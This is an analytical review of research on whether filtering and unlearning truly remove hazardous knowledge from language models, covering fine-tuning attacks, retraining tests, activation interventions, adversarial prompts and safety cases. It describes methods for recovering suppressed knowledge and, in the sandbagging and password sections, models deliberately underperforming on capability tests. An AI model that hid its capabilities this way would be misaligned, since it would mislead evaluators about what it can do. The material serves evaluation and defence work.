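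Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, whereas O'Brien and colleagues call it state of the art. Yet the largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover the capability, more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attack. The token counts aren't equivalent, because a protein token is one amino acid. The conclusions differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards that fail after a few hundred fine-tuning steps, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with what an attacker can afford.

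### Does it cost under $100 to undo the larger filter?

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues assume this was the time for all four runs, and estimate that one run that changes all the weights takes close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

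The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run. That would be 34 processor-hours and $170. The standard approximation favours the lower figure:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs.

O'Brien and colleagues' attack would take about 10 hours on an H100 at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, so an attacker with reasonably efficient software could repeat it for about $50.

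Maiwald and colleagues describe the 305 million tokens as what it takes to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after that much fine-tuning. The estimate is therefore for a partial recovery. Nobody has measured what a full recovery would take, and the papers in the forget set may not be enough, since the attack had already gone through them twice.

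O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, so they don't claim that computing costs protect the model. Computation was cheap in the other experiments too. At Maiwald and colleagues' rates, the attack on the largest DETER model would cost about four cents. If filtering protects an open-weight model, it does so mainly because the attacker lacks the right text to train on.

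### Reviving knowledge and teaching it

An attacker can revive hidden knowledge without text that contains it, which is why fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it. One sentence might be enough to teach the model a single date, such as when the WHO was founded. A technical field may take thousands of papers, and someone has to know which ones to choose.

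O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good training text to become the main obstacle. They infer from WMDP's $200,000 cost that a good collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and a great deal of expert time. The comparison is loose, because the $200,000 includes the benchmark's questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But text that explains how to make a real weapon is probably harder to find and check than WMDP's proxy material.

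The data for fine-tuning protein models is easy to collect because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of collecting it out of their estimate. They see more promise in controlling access to data on dangerous viruses. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that a model can't easily work out one family from the others.

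Some abilities come back without the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Part of what the filtered model seemed to lack was therefore general skill at predicting the effects of mutations, which it could learn from permitted data.

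Scale AI, a data company, describes a joint study of biological models trained on filtered data, such as Evo 2, which reads DNA. It warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. Filtering out a virus's genome still leaves the genomes of related organisms, which may be enough for some tasks.

Fine-tuning may also teach models less effectively than pretraining, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn less from text they see only after pretraining. How much this hinders an attacker depends on the quality and quantity of the text. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort of assembling hazardous text relates to what a model learns from it.

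## How each claim can be verified

Fine-tuning can recover knowledge a model already had or add new knowledge, and the final test score may be the same either way. Anyone checking a developer's claim faces a similar ambiguity. If a model wrongly gives 1949 as the founding year of the WHO, or declines to name a year, the cause could be absence, inaccessibility or non-use.

A wrong answer is no better evidence of ignorance than a refusal. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the prompt also stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, close to chance. The researchers traced the drop to a single refusal-related feature that stopped certain attention heads from attending to the right answer. Counteracting this feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Anyone who saw only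 the 48.1 per cent score would have concluded that the model didn't know the subject.

### Flaws of multiple-choice tests

WMDP's four-choice format can also make a model appear to have lost its knowledge of biology when it has only stopped answering with a letter. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compares models' written answers to WMDP's biology questions with the probabilities they gave to the options and with what probes could read from their activations. Some unlearned models scored low because they no longer answered in the required format. If the scoring program found no valid choice in a reply, it recorded 25 per cent, the score for guessing.

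Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested published unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news article on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some models scored close to 25 per cent in the usual lettered format. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

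A model that never learned the subject would also beat 25 per cent on such a test, because the right answer often sounds the most plausible. The figure would be more informative if compared with a filtered model's score. But Shone and Dunlap also changed the models directly. According to 凤凰网, each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to return some of the suppressed answers to first place. In related work on ordinary facts, deleting a single fact usually took between 44 and 273 neurons. The few dozen that the researchers reset are therefore more likely to control access to the answers than to store them.

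Indirect questions can reveal knowledge that direct ones miss. Answering "How old was the United Nations when the WHO began?" requires the same year as answering "When did the WHO begin?", plus one more step. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods and most of the models tested, such multi-step questions recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge than single-step ones.

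### The retraining test

To test for absence, an examiner needs a way to undo any hiding without teaching the model the answer. Deeb and Roger do this by splitting the facts into two groups:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and should lose, such that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. The year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year *Pac-Man* came out are independent in this sense.
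2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a set T, for training, and a set V, for validation.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

The model can't learn the answers to V from T, since T contains nothing about V. If accuracy on V rises to its old level after training on T, the answers must already have been in the weights, and the training must have undone whatever kept the model from giving them.

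Deeb and Roger mainly used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that it was harder for a method to succeed by impairing the model's answers in only one format. Each test used 628 questions as T and 157 as V. The main results cover only models whose accuracy fell by no more than 5 per cent on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

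| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major twentieth-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, grouped into subjects with little in common | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without duplicates or tests of skill | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

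The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

Retraining the original as well makes the comparison fair, because practice on T can improve any model's handling of the question format.

The rate doesn't allow for guessing, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original model gets 60 per cent of V right after retraining and the unlearned model gets 54 per cent. The recovery rate is

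54 / 60 = 90 per cent.

But a model that knew nothing would still get 25 per cent of four-choice questions right, so its recovery rate would be 25 / 60, or 42 per cent. Subtracting the guesses from both scores gives

(54 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 29 / 35 ≈ 83 per cent.

If the original scored 60 per cent, the 88 per cent that Deeb and Roger report would become about 79 per cent after this correction. They also picked the training settings that gave the best result on V, which slightly favours the attacker. Neither point changes the conclusion that the methods left most of the information in place. Retraining still recovered most of the historical dates even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other questions dropped to 25 per cent.

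### Facts that a model learned late

The invented birthdays gave the opposite result for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts to a model in a superficial way that unlearning can easily reverse. If so, tests that first fine-tune a model on invented facts, as TOFU does with facts about invented authors, may make unlearning look better than it is. They had only one such dataset, so their work doesn't show how general the problem is.

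Their first version of the dataset gave a few names more than one birthday. With these duplicates, retraining did recover the facts, which led them to the opposite conclusion. The result changed after a reviewer's question exposed the mistake and they corrected it. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2 per cent. This is close to guessing, which confirms that the corrected facts are independent.

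The low recovery could also be because the retraining test can't detect facts of this kind. Deeb and Roger checked this by building a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays, until the model got 98 per cent of them right. They then froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half, so the stored birthdays couldn't change. They had the model keep other people's birthdays so that only particular people's would be hidden. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the hidden birthdays and was 82 per cent on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83 per cent.

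A high score on V therefore refutes absence if the facts are independent, but a low score shows only that one attack failed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test, because uncovering the facts in T would not then help uncover those in V. The test also does not cover skills such as programming.

### The password objection

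A model could also pass the retraining test if its knowledge is conditional. Suppose a developer trains it to give the WHO's founding year only when the prompt contains a secret password, and otherwise to behave as if it had never learned the year. An examiner who doesn't know the password retrains the model on T. If the retraining doesn't weaken the password requirement, the model keeps guessing on V and seems to lack facts that are in its weights.

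The trick works only if the condition survives fine-tuning. Roger argues that this is unlikely when the examiner has the weights and reasonable resources, because trying new training settings is much easier than defending against all of them. Deeb and Roger tested this on RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model.

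Roger concedes that a method that did withstand such attacks would undermine the test. If examiners then failed to recover a fact, that would be weak evidence that the model lacked it, even if nobody had set a password, because the method could be protecting knowledge still in the model. Better tamper resistance would make absence harder to verify, and examiners would have to rely more on how the developer made the model.

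### Reference models and training records

A filtered reference model shows how a model without the relevant knowledge scores on a given test, which can be well above zero. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports results on TOFU's invented authors, where the original model's answers had a word-overlap score of about 90 out of 100 against the correct ones. A model retrained without those authors still scored about 40, because its answers could repeat words from the question and follow the usual form of a biography. With a tenth of the authors to forget, an unlearning method called SOUL scored 34.7, below the retrained model's 40.2. The usual rule that lower is better would therefore rank SOUL above a model that never learned the facts.

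Yoon and colleagues criticise this rule because a model that refuses everything can score zero while behaving nothing like the retrained one. TOFU includes a retrained reference model, but they point out that several later papers used the benchmark without it. MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks, but its tests of memorised text and knowledge count lower overlap as success. WMDP has no reference model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released can partly fill that role, but only for biology and for models of the same size.

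A reference model also provides a control for the retraining test. If training the reference model on T raises its score on V, then T reveals some of the answers, and a similar rise in the unlearned model does not show that it retained the knowledge. Training a very large reference model would take about as much compute as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. A smaller one might be a poor guide, since larger models can infer more from the text they keep.

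When a developer claims that a model never learned the subject, the training records matter as much as any test. The developer can keep the filter's settings, the list of documents it dropped, and proof that the released weights came from the filtered run. An outside examiner can then search the remaining documents for facts that should be missing. If the examiner finds one, the filter leaked, though the model may not have learned the fact. An empty search is weaker evidence that the filter worked, because a search for known terms misses unexpected wording. The examiner also can't tell from the records what a model can work out from permitted text.

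### What a failed probe shows

A claim of inaccessibility applies to a class of readers, such as linear probes, so an examiner can test it by training the best reader in that class and trying it on new examples. If a linear probe does no better than a constant guess, that result supports the claim for linear readers at that layer and on prompts like those tested. A single successful probe refutes the claim, unless the probe learned the facts themselves during its training. Running the same probe on a filtered model can rule out that possibility.

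A failed probe is weak evidence about what a model's weights contain. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models even though people can still extract hazardous knowledge with the right prompts. They also ran the retraining test on the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, and the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Because RMU disturbs the activations, later layers may never retrieve the stored fact, and a probe can't read a fact that isn't in the activations.

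This helps explain a disagreement about RMU. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* treats RMU as robust removal because the written answers, option probabilities and probes gave similar results. But all three depend on what the model computes after RMU has disturbed the activations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of removal than agreement between three independent tests would be.

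### Removing the disturbance

Examiners can learn more by trying to undo the interference. 凤凰网 describes two kinds of interference in the models that Shone and Dunlap studied. With some methods, including those that did best on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance in the model's computations. With two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disturbance moved the activations in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

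Gradient ascent, NPO and TAR work differently. Models trained with these methods seem to compute the answer partway through the network and then suppress it near the output. A group of neurons that are normally active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR. An examiner who probed only the last layer could miss an answer that was readable a few layers earlier.

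An intervention of this kind is good evidence only if it couldn't have supplied the answer. To ensure this, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate set of invented authors to calculate the direction in which unlearning moves activations. These were made by shuffling the authors the model was allowed to keep. Correcting the unlearned model's activations with this direction recovered more than half of the lost performance on the English forget set. It also recovered some of the facts in other languages, particularly Chinese, although the direction came from English text alone. A control vector had much less effect.

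Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject is another way to undo the interference without teaching the answer. In 2026 a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, which can't have taught them virology. The RMU version's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, close to the original model's 73.2 per cent, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. The gradient difference version's biology accuracy also rose, from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent, but so did its general knowledge score, from 24.9 to 54.7 per cent. Unlearning had badly damaged that model's general abilities and the fine-tuning had repaired them, so the higher biology score doesn't show that hazardous knowledge in particular had been hidden.

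*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case, in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model without restoring the target knowledge. A recovery test therefore needs to measure general ability as well as performance on the hazardous questions. TRIAGE also reports that models barely changed by unlearning recovered almost nothing under the same attack, as expected if the gains in other models come from undoing the unlearning.

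The experiments on the six Llama models also showed how much a multiple-choice score can exaggerate recovery. After removing the direction that separated the unlearned model from the original, the researcher read the models' explanations on questions where their answers had changed. For RMU and a variant of it, only 40 to 47 per cent of the explanations supported the right answer. Others contradicted it or were incoherent. Lasting damage from unlearning was part of the cause, since the explanations were often faulty even on questions where the model's correct answer hadn't changed.

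The same researcher tried removing the refusal direction. In the one model where this worked cleanly, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 per cent to zero, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve. Whatever was suppressing that model's accuracy on biology was separate from its refusal mechanism, so testing one provides little evidence about the other.

### How far testing can bound a failure rate

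Non-use means that a model has the knowledge but doesn't act on it over a stated range of prompts. One correct answer that it couldn't have guessed is enough to show that it has the knowledge. The rest is a claim about how often it acts on the knowledge, and one clear failure within that range refutes any promise that it never does.

If nothing fails, statistics can limit how high the rate might be. Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a randomly chosen prompt. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

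(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. That still allows 1,000 harmful answers in a million requests. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that grading catches every failure. If an automated grader misses half of the harmful answers, finding none in 3,000 trials only puts an upper bound of about 0.2 per cent on the failure rate.

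A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If all 3,000 were direct questions in English, the result doesn't cover questions in Swahili, long conversations or text optimised by an attacker's software. Attackers look for prompts unlike those the developer tried, and they can make many attempts. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

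The same arithmetic applies to the records of a filtered model. If an examiner reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents out of 400 million that passed the filter and finds nothing hazardous, as many as 0.1 per cent of the 400 million, or 400,000 documents, could still be hazardous. Random sampling can therefore detect a filter that misses a lot of hazardous material, but it can't show that none remains.

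### Attacking models that seem to have forgotten

Tests with hostile prompts try to cover some of what ordinary questions miss. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues ran one at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reported in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026) describes the result as a gap between a model seeming to forget information and that information being resistant to recovery.

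They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. Two of the methods, SimNPO and AltPO, are variants of NPO. A second language model wrote prompts to extract the answers to 40 questions about the two authors, and rewrote the prompts that failed. It used eight kinds of attack, such as claiming authority or giving the Llama model a text to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

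| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality on ordinary questions | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Success of direct requests | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Success of appeals to authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Success of multiple-choice prompts | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Success of text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

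TOFU's forget quality metric statistically compares an unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors, and a value near 1 means the two hardly differ. SimNPO scores close to 1, but the attacks succeeded almost as often against the four unlearned models as against the model without unlearning (87.5 per cent).

These percentages probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues give no success rate for a model never trained on the authors, which would sometimes succeed by luck. In their main example, a prompt made the SimNPO model output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. In another case, the scoring model gave 0.739 to a reply that got both parents' occupations wrong. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the automatic verdict was right in seven.

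Some of the recoveries are much harder to explain as guesses. One model correctly named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. Another reproduced, almost word for word, a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing. So prompts alone can recover some of the supposedly forgotten facts, which refutes the claim that those facts are absent from the models. Direct requests worked about as well as most of the disguised ones, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the difference between the two measures rather than from clever prompting.

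Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 replies, or 2.95 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In this test, Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if it shared enough words with the reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would have shared almost no words with it, so this method may have missed leaks in the languages with a rate of zero.

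### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a test because its training taught it to do badly on tests of that kind, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this so that it looks safe, or a model could learn to recognise dangerous-capability tests and underperform on them. Either way, non-use looks like absence, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

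Fine-tuning on correct answers is one of the better countermeasures, because it trains the model to stop holding back. The retraining test does this on T. Accuracy on V, which is left out of the retraining, then shows whether the model had been withholding those answers too. The password objection still applies if the model continues to hold back after the training. Accuracy well below chance is another warning sign, but a model that aimed for exactly 25 per cent would not show it.

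### Arguments from inability

Developers use such tests to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not provide the dangerous help even if somebody tried hard to get it, so the developer doesn't need to show that refusals or monitoring would work. The developer has to identify the tasks that the harm requires and choose tests that are no harder, so that a model that fails the tests would also fail the tasks. The developer must also try to get the model's best performance on the tests, with at least as much skill and access as a realistic attacker.

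Absence fits this argument best because it holds for every method of extracting knowledge from the weights. Inaccessibility can support the argument only if the attacker is limited to the readers that the claim covers. If a company hosts a model and nobody outside can fine-tune it or alter its activations, it may be enough that the model's own later layers can't read the knowledge under any prompt. An argument based on inaccessibility fails once an attacker has the weights and can train new readers, so an open-weight release calls for worst-case fine-tuning beforehand.

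Non-use can't support an inability argument, since a model that declines to use its knowledge is able to use it. A developer who relies on refusal needs to argue instead that the safeguards fail rarely enough and that monitoring will catch enough of the failures. The 0.1 per cent bound belongs in that kind of argument.

The weak point in verifying unlearned models is drawing out their best performance. Shankar and colleagues note that no standard benchmark tests these models against an attacker who has the weights, knows which method the developer used and adapts to it. They conclude that existing results can't certify a model against such an attacker. A WMDP score near 25 per cent after unlearning is therefore a poor basis for an inability argument about an open-weight model, unless the developer has also tried to recover the knowledge and failed.

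## When the missing knowledge can be supplied or worked out again

An inability argument has to cover what a person can do with a model, and the absence of knowledge from the model's weights doesn't settle that. A user can supply missing knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. A model that reasons well may also use ordinary science to work out something it never read. Some harms require no special knowledge, only a general skill or a willingness to help. Critics of filtering expect all of these problems to matter more as models improve.

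### Answering with the paper at hand

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn them into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had to have a single right answer that experts would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

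Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Finding a stated fact in a paragraph takes general reading skill, which a biology filter doesn't remove. Because the abstracts made the questions trivial, the result doesn't show that the models could combine findings from many papers into a working method. But these were weak models, and current ones can read far more at once. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Documents in the WMDP biology forget set average about 6,200 tokens, so about 160 of them would fit in one prompt.

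Circuit-broken models, by contrast, tended not to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on text about the subject, and the model presumably does this whether the text comes from its own memory or from the user.

### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

Because the two defences have different weaknesses, O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. The table shows how each defence did on the biology questions.

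| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 solved questions in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection | Robust |
| Optimised changes to the activations | Better when the model rates each answer alone | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training | More resistant than either |
| Abstract in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Durable | Fails early | Perhaps slightly more durable than filtering |
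| Fine-tuning, with the abstract in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the second attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's activations that made it answer 32 questions correctly, then tested the change on other questions. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not when a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They suspect that the change brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

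The last row matters most to anyone relying on layered defences. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the knowledge that the filter kept out. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore helps most against an attacker who can write prompts but can't fine-tune the model.

Filtering can still help when a model can look up the missing knowledge, because other safeguards can fail. Ordinary fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, for example, and the filtered model then still lacks whatever knowledge the attacker can't supply. Some critics argue that filtering is redundant because a developer needs refusals or monitoring anyway to stop a filtered model that can look everything up, but they would be right only if those safeguards were reliable.

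A company that hosts its own model could benefit from the filter's weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

### What a model adds to a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues originally responded to the open-book result by arguing that anyone who can search for the right passage can also read it, so the model offers them little extra help. This argument is convincing for their own test, which they designed so that a non-expert with the abstract could easily answer it.

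O'Brien (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, has since withdrawn this reply, describing it as a product of the chatbot era of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien already knew how to program but still got "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that ran experiments day and night. An agent can save its user a great deal of work even when the user could do all of it. One researcher's experience with programming is weak evidence about laboratory work, where an agent can't do the physical steps. But it undermines the original reply's assumption that a model which only looks things up offers nothing a search engine doesn't.

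O'Brien now thinks the 2025 paper was too optimistic about filtering. In O'Brien's view, aggressive filtering may work for a time, but a robust safeguard for open-weight models would also have to stop them from reasoning about hazardous material in a prompt. Researchers don't yet know how to do that in a way that survives fine-tuning.

### Reasoning back from general science

A reader had raised a different objection with O'Brien on the same forum. If a filtered model can't answer a request for bomb-making instructions, the user could instead ask how to build a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. A model that knows physics and chemistry might then reconstruct what the filter removed. The reader argued that to prevent this, a developer would have to remove the physics and chemistry as well, or severely impair the model's reasoning. Other critics add that people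 invented every existing weapon without instructions, so a sufficiently intelligent model could reinvent them.

How well a model can work out missing knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Let K be everything the model keeps and Y the missing answer. The conditional entropy H(Y | K) measures how much uncertainty about Y would remain after unlimited reasoning from K. If Y is a mathematical theorem whose axioms are in K, the entropy is zero, so the model needs only time and skill to derive it. If Y is the founding year of the WHO and K leaves 1948 and 1949 equally likely, the entropy is one bit, and further reasoning cannot reduce it.

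Some knowledge in hazardous biology has to be learned from a source, and some can be worked out by reasoning. One WMDP question is about which mutations appeared consistently in a particular influenza experiment, and a model that has never read the results can at best make an informed guess. Another is about what properties a biological agent needs to be effective for terrorism, and a thoughtful person could work out much of the answer. Measured values and laboratory details mostly have to be learned from a source, while general strategy and the reasons for each step are easier to work out.

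Leaving out even arbitrary details gives limited protection if the user can test guesses. Suppose a procedure has ten settings, and a model can narrow each to four plausible values. The user may need to try up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations if they learn only whether the whole procedure worked, but at most 40 if they can test each setting separately. Search shortens the process further, because published papers often contain the measured values that reasoning can't provide.

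### Experiments on inferring what is missing

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that no training document contains. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five places with meaningless labels. One of these places, "City 50337", was Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. The models could then often answer questions about what country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In four other tasks, models made similar inferences, such as working out a coin's bias from individual tosses. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them.

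Deleting a conclusion may therefore not be enough if the clues to it remain. However, the models had about 5,000 clues for each city and had already learned a great deal about Paris. They were attaching a new label to something familiar, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar procedure. The researchers also found that the models' ability to infer conclusions from clues was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

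Zhao, Luo and colleagues came closer to testing re-derivation in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They used unlearning to suppress each of 20 well-known algorithms in turn. They then gave the model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm, and let it run code and revise its attempts. A solution counted only if it passed every test within a time limit. The table shows the average share of successful attempts across all 20 algorithms.

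| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, standard version | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, reasoning version | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters, reasoning | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

There were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints. The models recovered simple algorithms easily. The Qwen reasoning model recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 96.1 per cent of attempts, but it never recovered Strassen's much less obvious method for multiplying matrices.

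Both the successes and the failures are ambiguous. Unlearning may leave an algorithm in the weights, so some apparent reinventions could be memories. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on these models' ability to reinvent. Failures could also come from a blocked memory. Preventing models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing their weights, lowered success by an average of 23.2 percentage points. General damage can't explain the Strassen result for Qwen, at least, because the model scored 81.3 on a mathematics competition before unlearning and 81.1 after.

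The hints show that two incomplete sources of knowledge can be enough when combined. Gemma never reinvented Strassen's method on its own, but it succeeded in 88.3 per cent of attempts when given a step-by-step description. A model that can't work out a procedure may still be very good at following one it is given.

These small models are a poor guide to the strongest ones of 2026. The reader who raised the objection with O'Brien conceded in the same comment that language models had so far been bad at innovation. Zhao and colleagues point to systems such as AlphaEvolve, which have found algorithms better than the best human designs on selected tasks. Their own results suggest that reasoning helps. Of the two Qwen models, which are the same size, the reasoning version recovered 50 per cent of the algorithms and the standard version 30 per cent. Feedback on failed attempts helped the reasoning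 version succeed more often, but only on algorithms it had already recovered without feedback.

Longer reasoning can also weaken inaccessibility. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU removed a reasoning model's final answers but left clues in its written reasoning, for instance that option B was probably correct. Anyone who can read that reasoning may get the answer from it.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a better test. Researchers would remove a result from a model along with the material that leads to it, then give the model a set of basic tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests would judge whether the model can derive the result again. The model might still remember some of what was removed, so a model that never saw the result would be a cleaner test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one candidate, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained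 only on English text published before 1930. Researchers could ask such a model to derive later discoveries.

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a strong reasoning model trained on filtered data can rebuild a hazardous procedure. The argument that it could therefore rests on analogy, as does any confidence that filtering would prevent it.

### What neighbouring science has to go

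Absence, as defined here, allows a model to infer a missing fact from what it keeps. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, study a stricter aim that rules this out. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of logical rules. Write Ω(K \ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. The model has *deeply* unlearned a fact k if

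k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

Suppose developers want to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier, it can still derive the missing fact. Developers must therefore also remove one of those two facts, and at least one fact from every other chain of reasoning that leads to the target.

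Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. They tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. The methods could remove a single target fact without much other damage, but the fact could still be deduced from others. When the methods also blocked the deductions, they destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts.

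Some of that damage, like the knowledge holes found in other unlearning experiments, comes from imprecise methods. But even a perfect method would have to remove some true and harmless premises. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it and deciding which to remove. Removing one marriage from a family tree does little harm, but the premises behind a dangerous inference in biology may also support vaccine research. Barez and colleagues also warn that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes.

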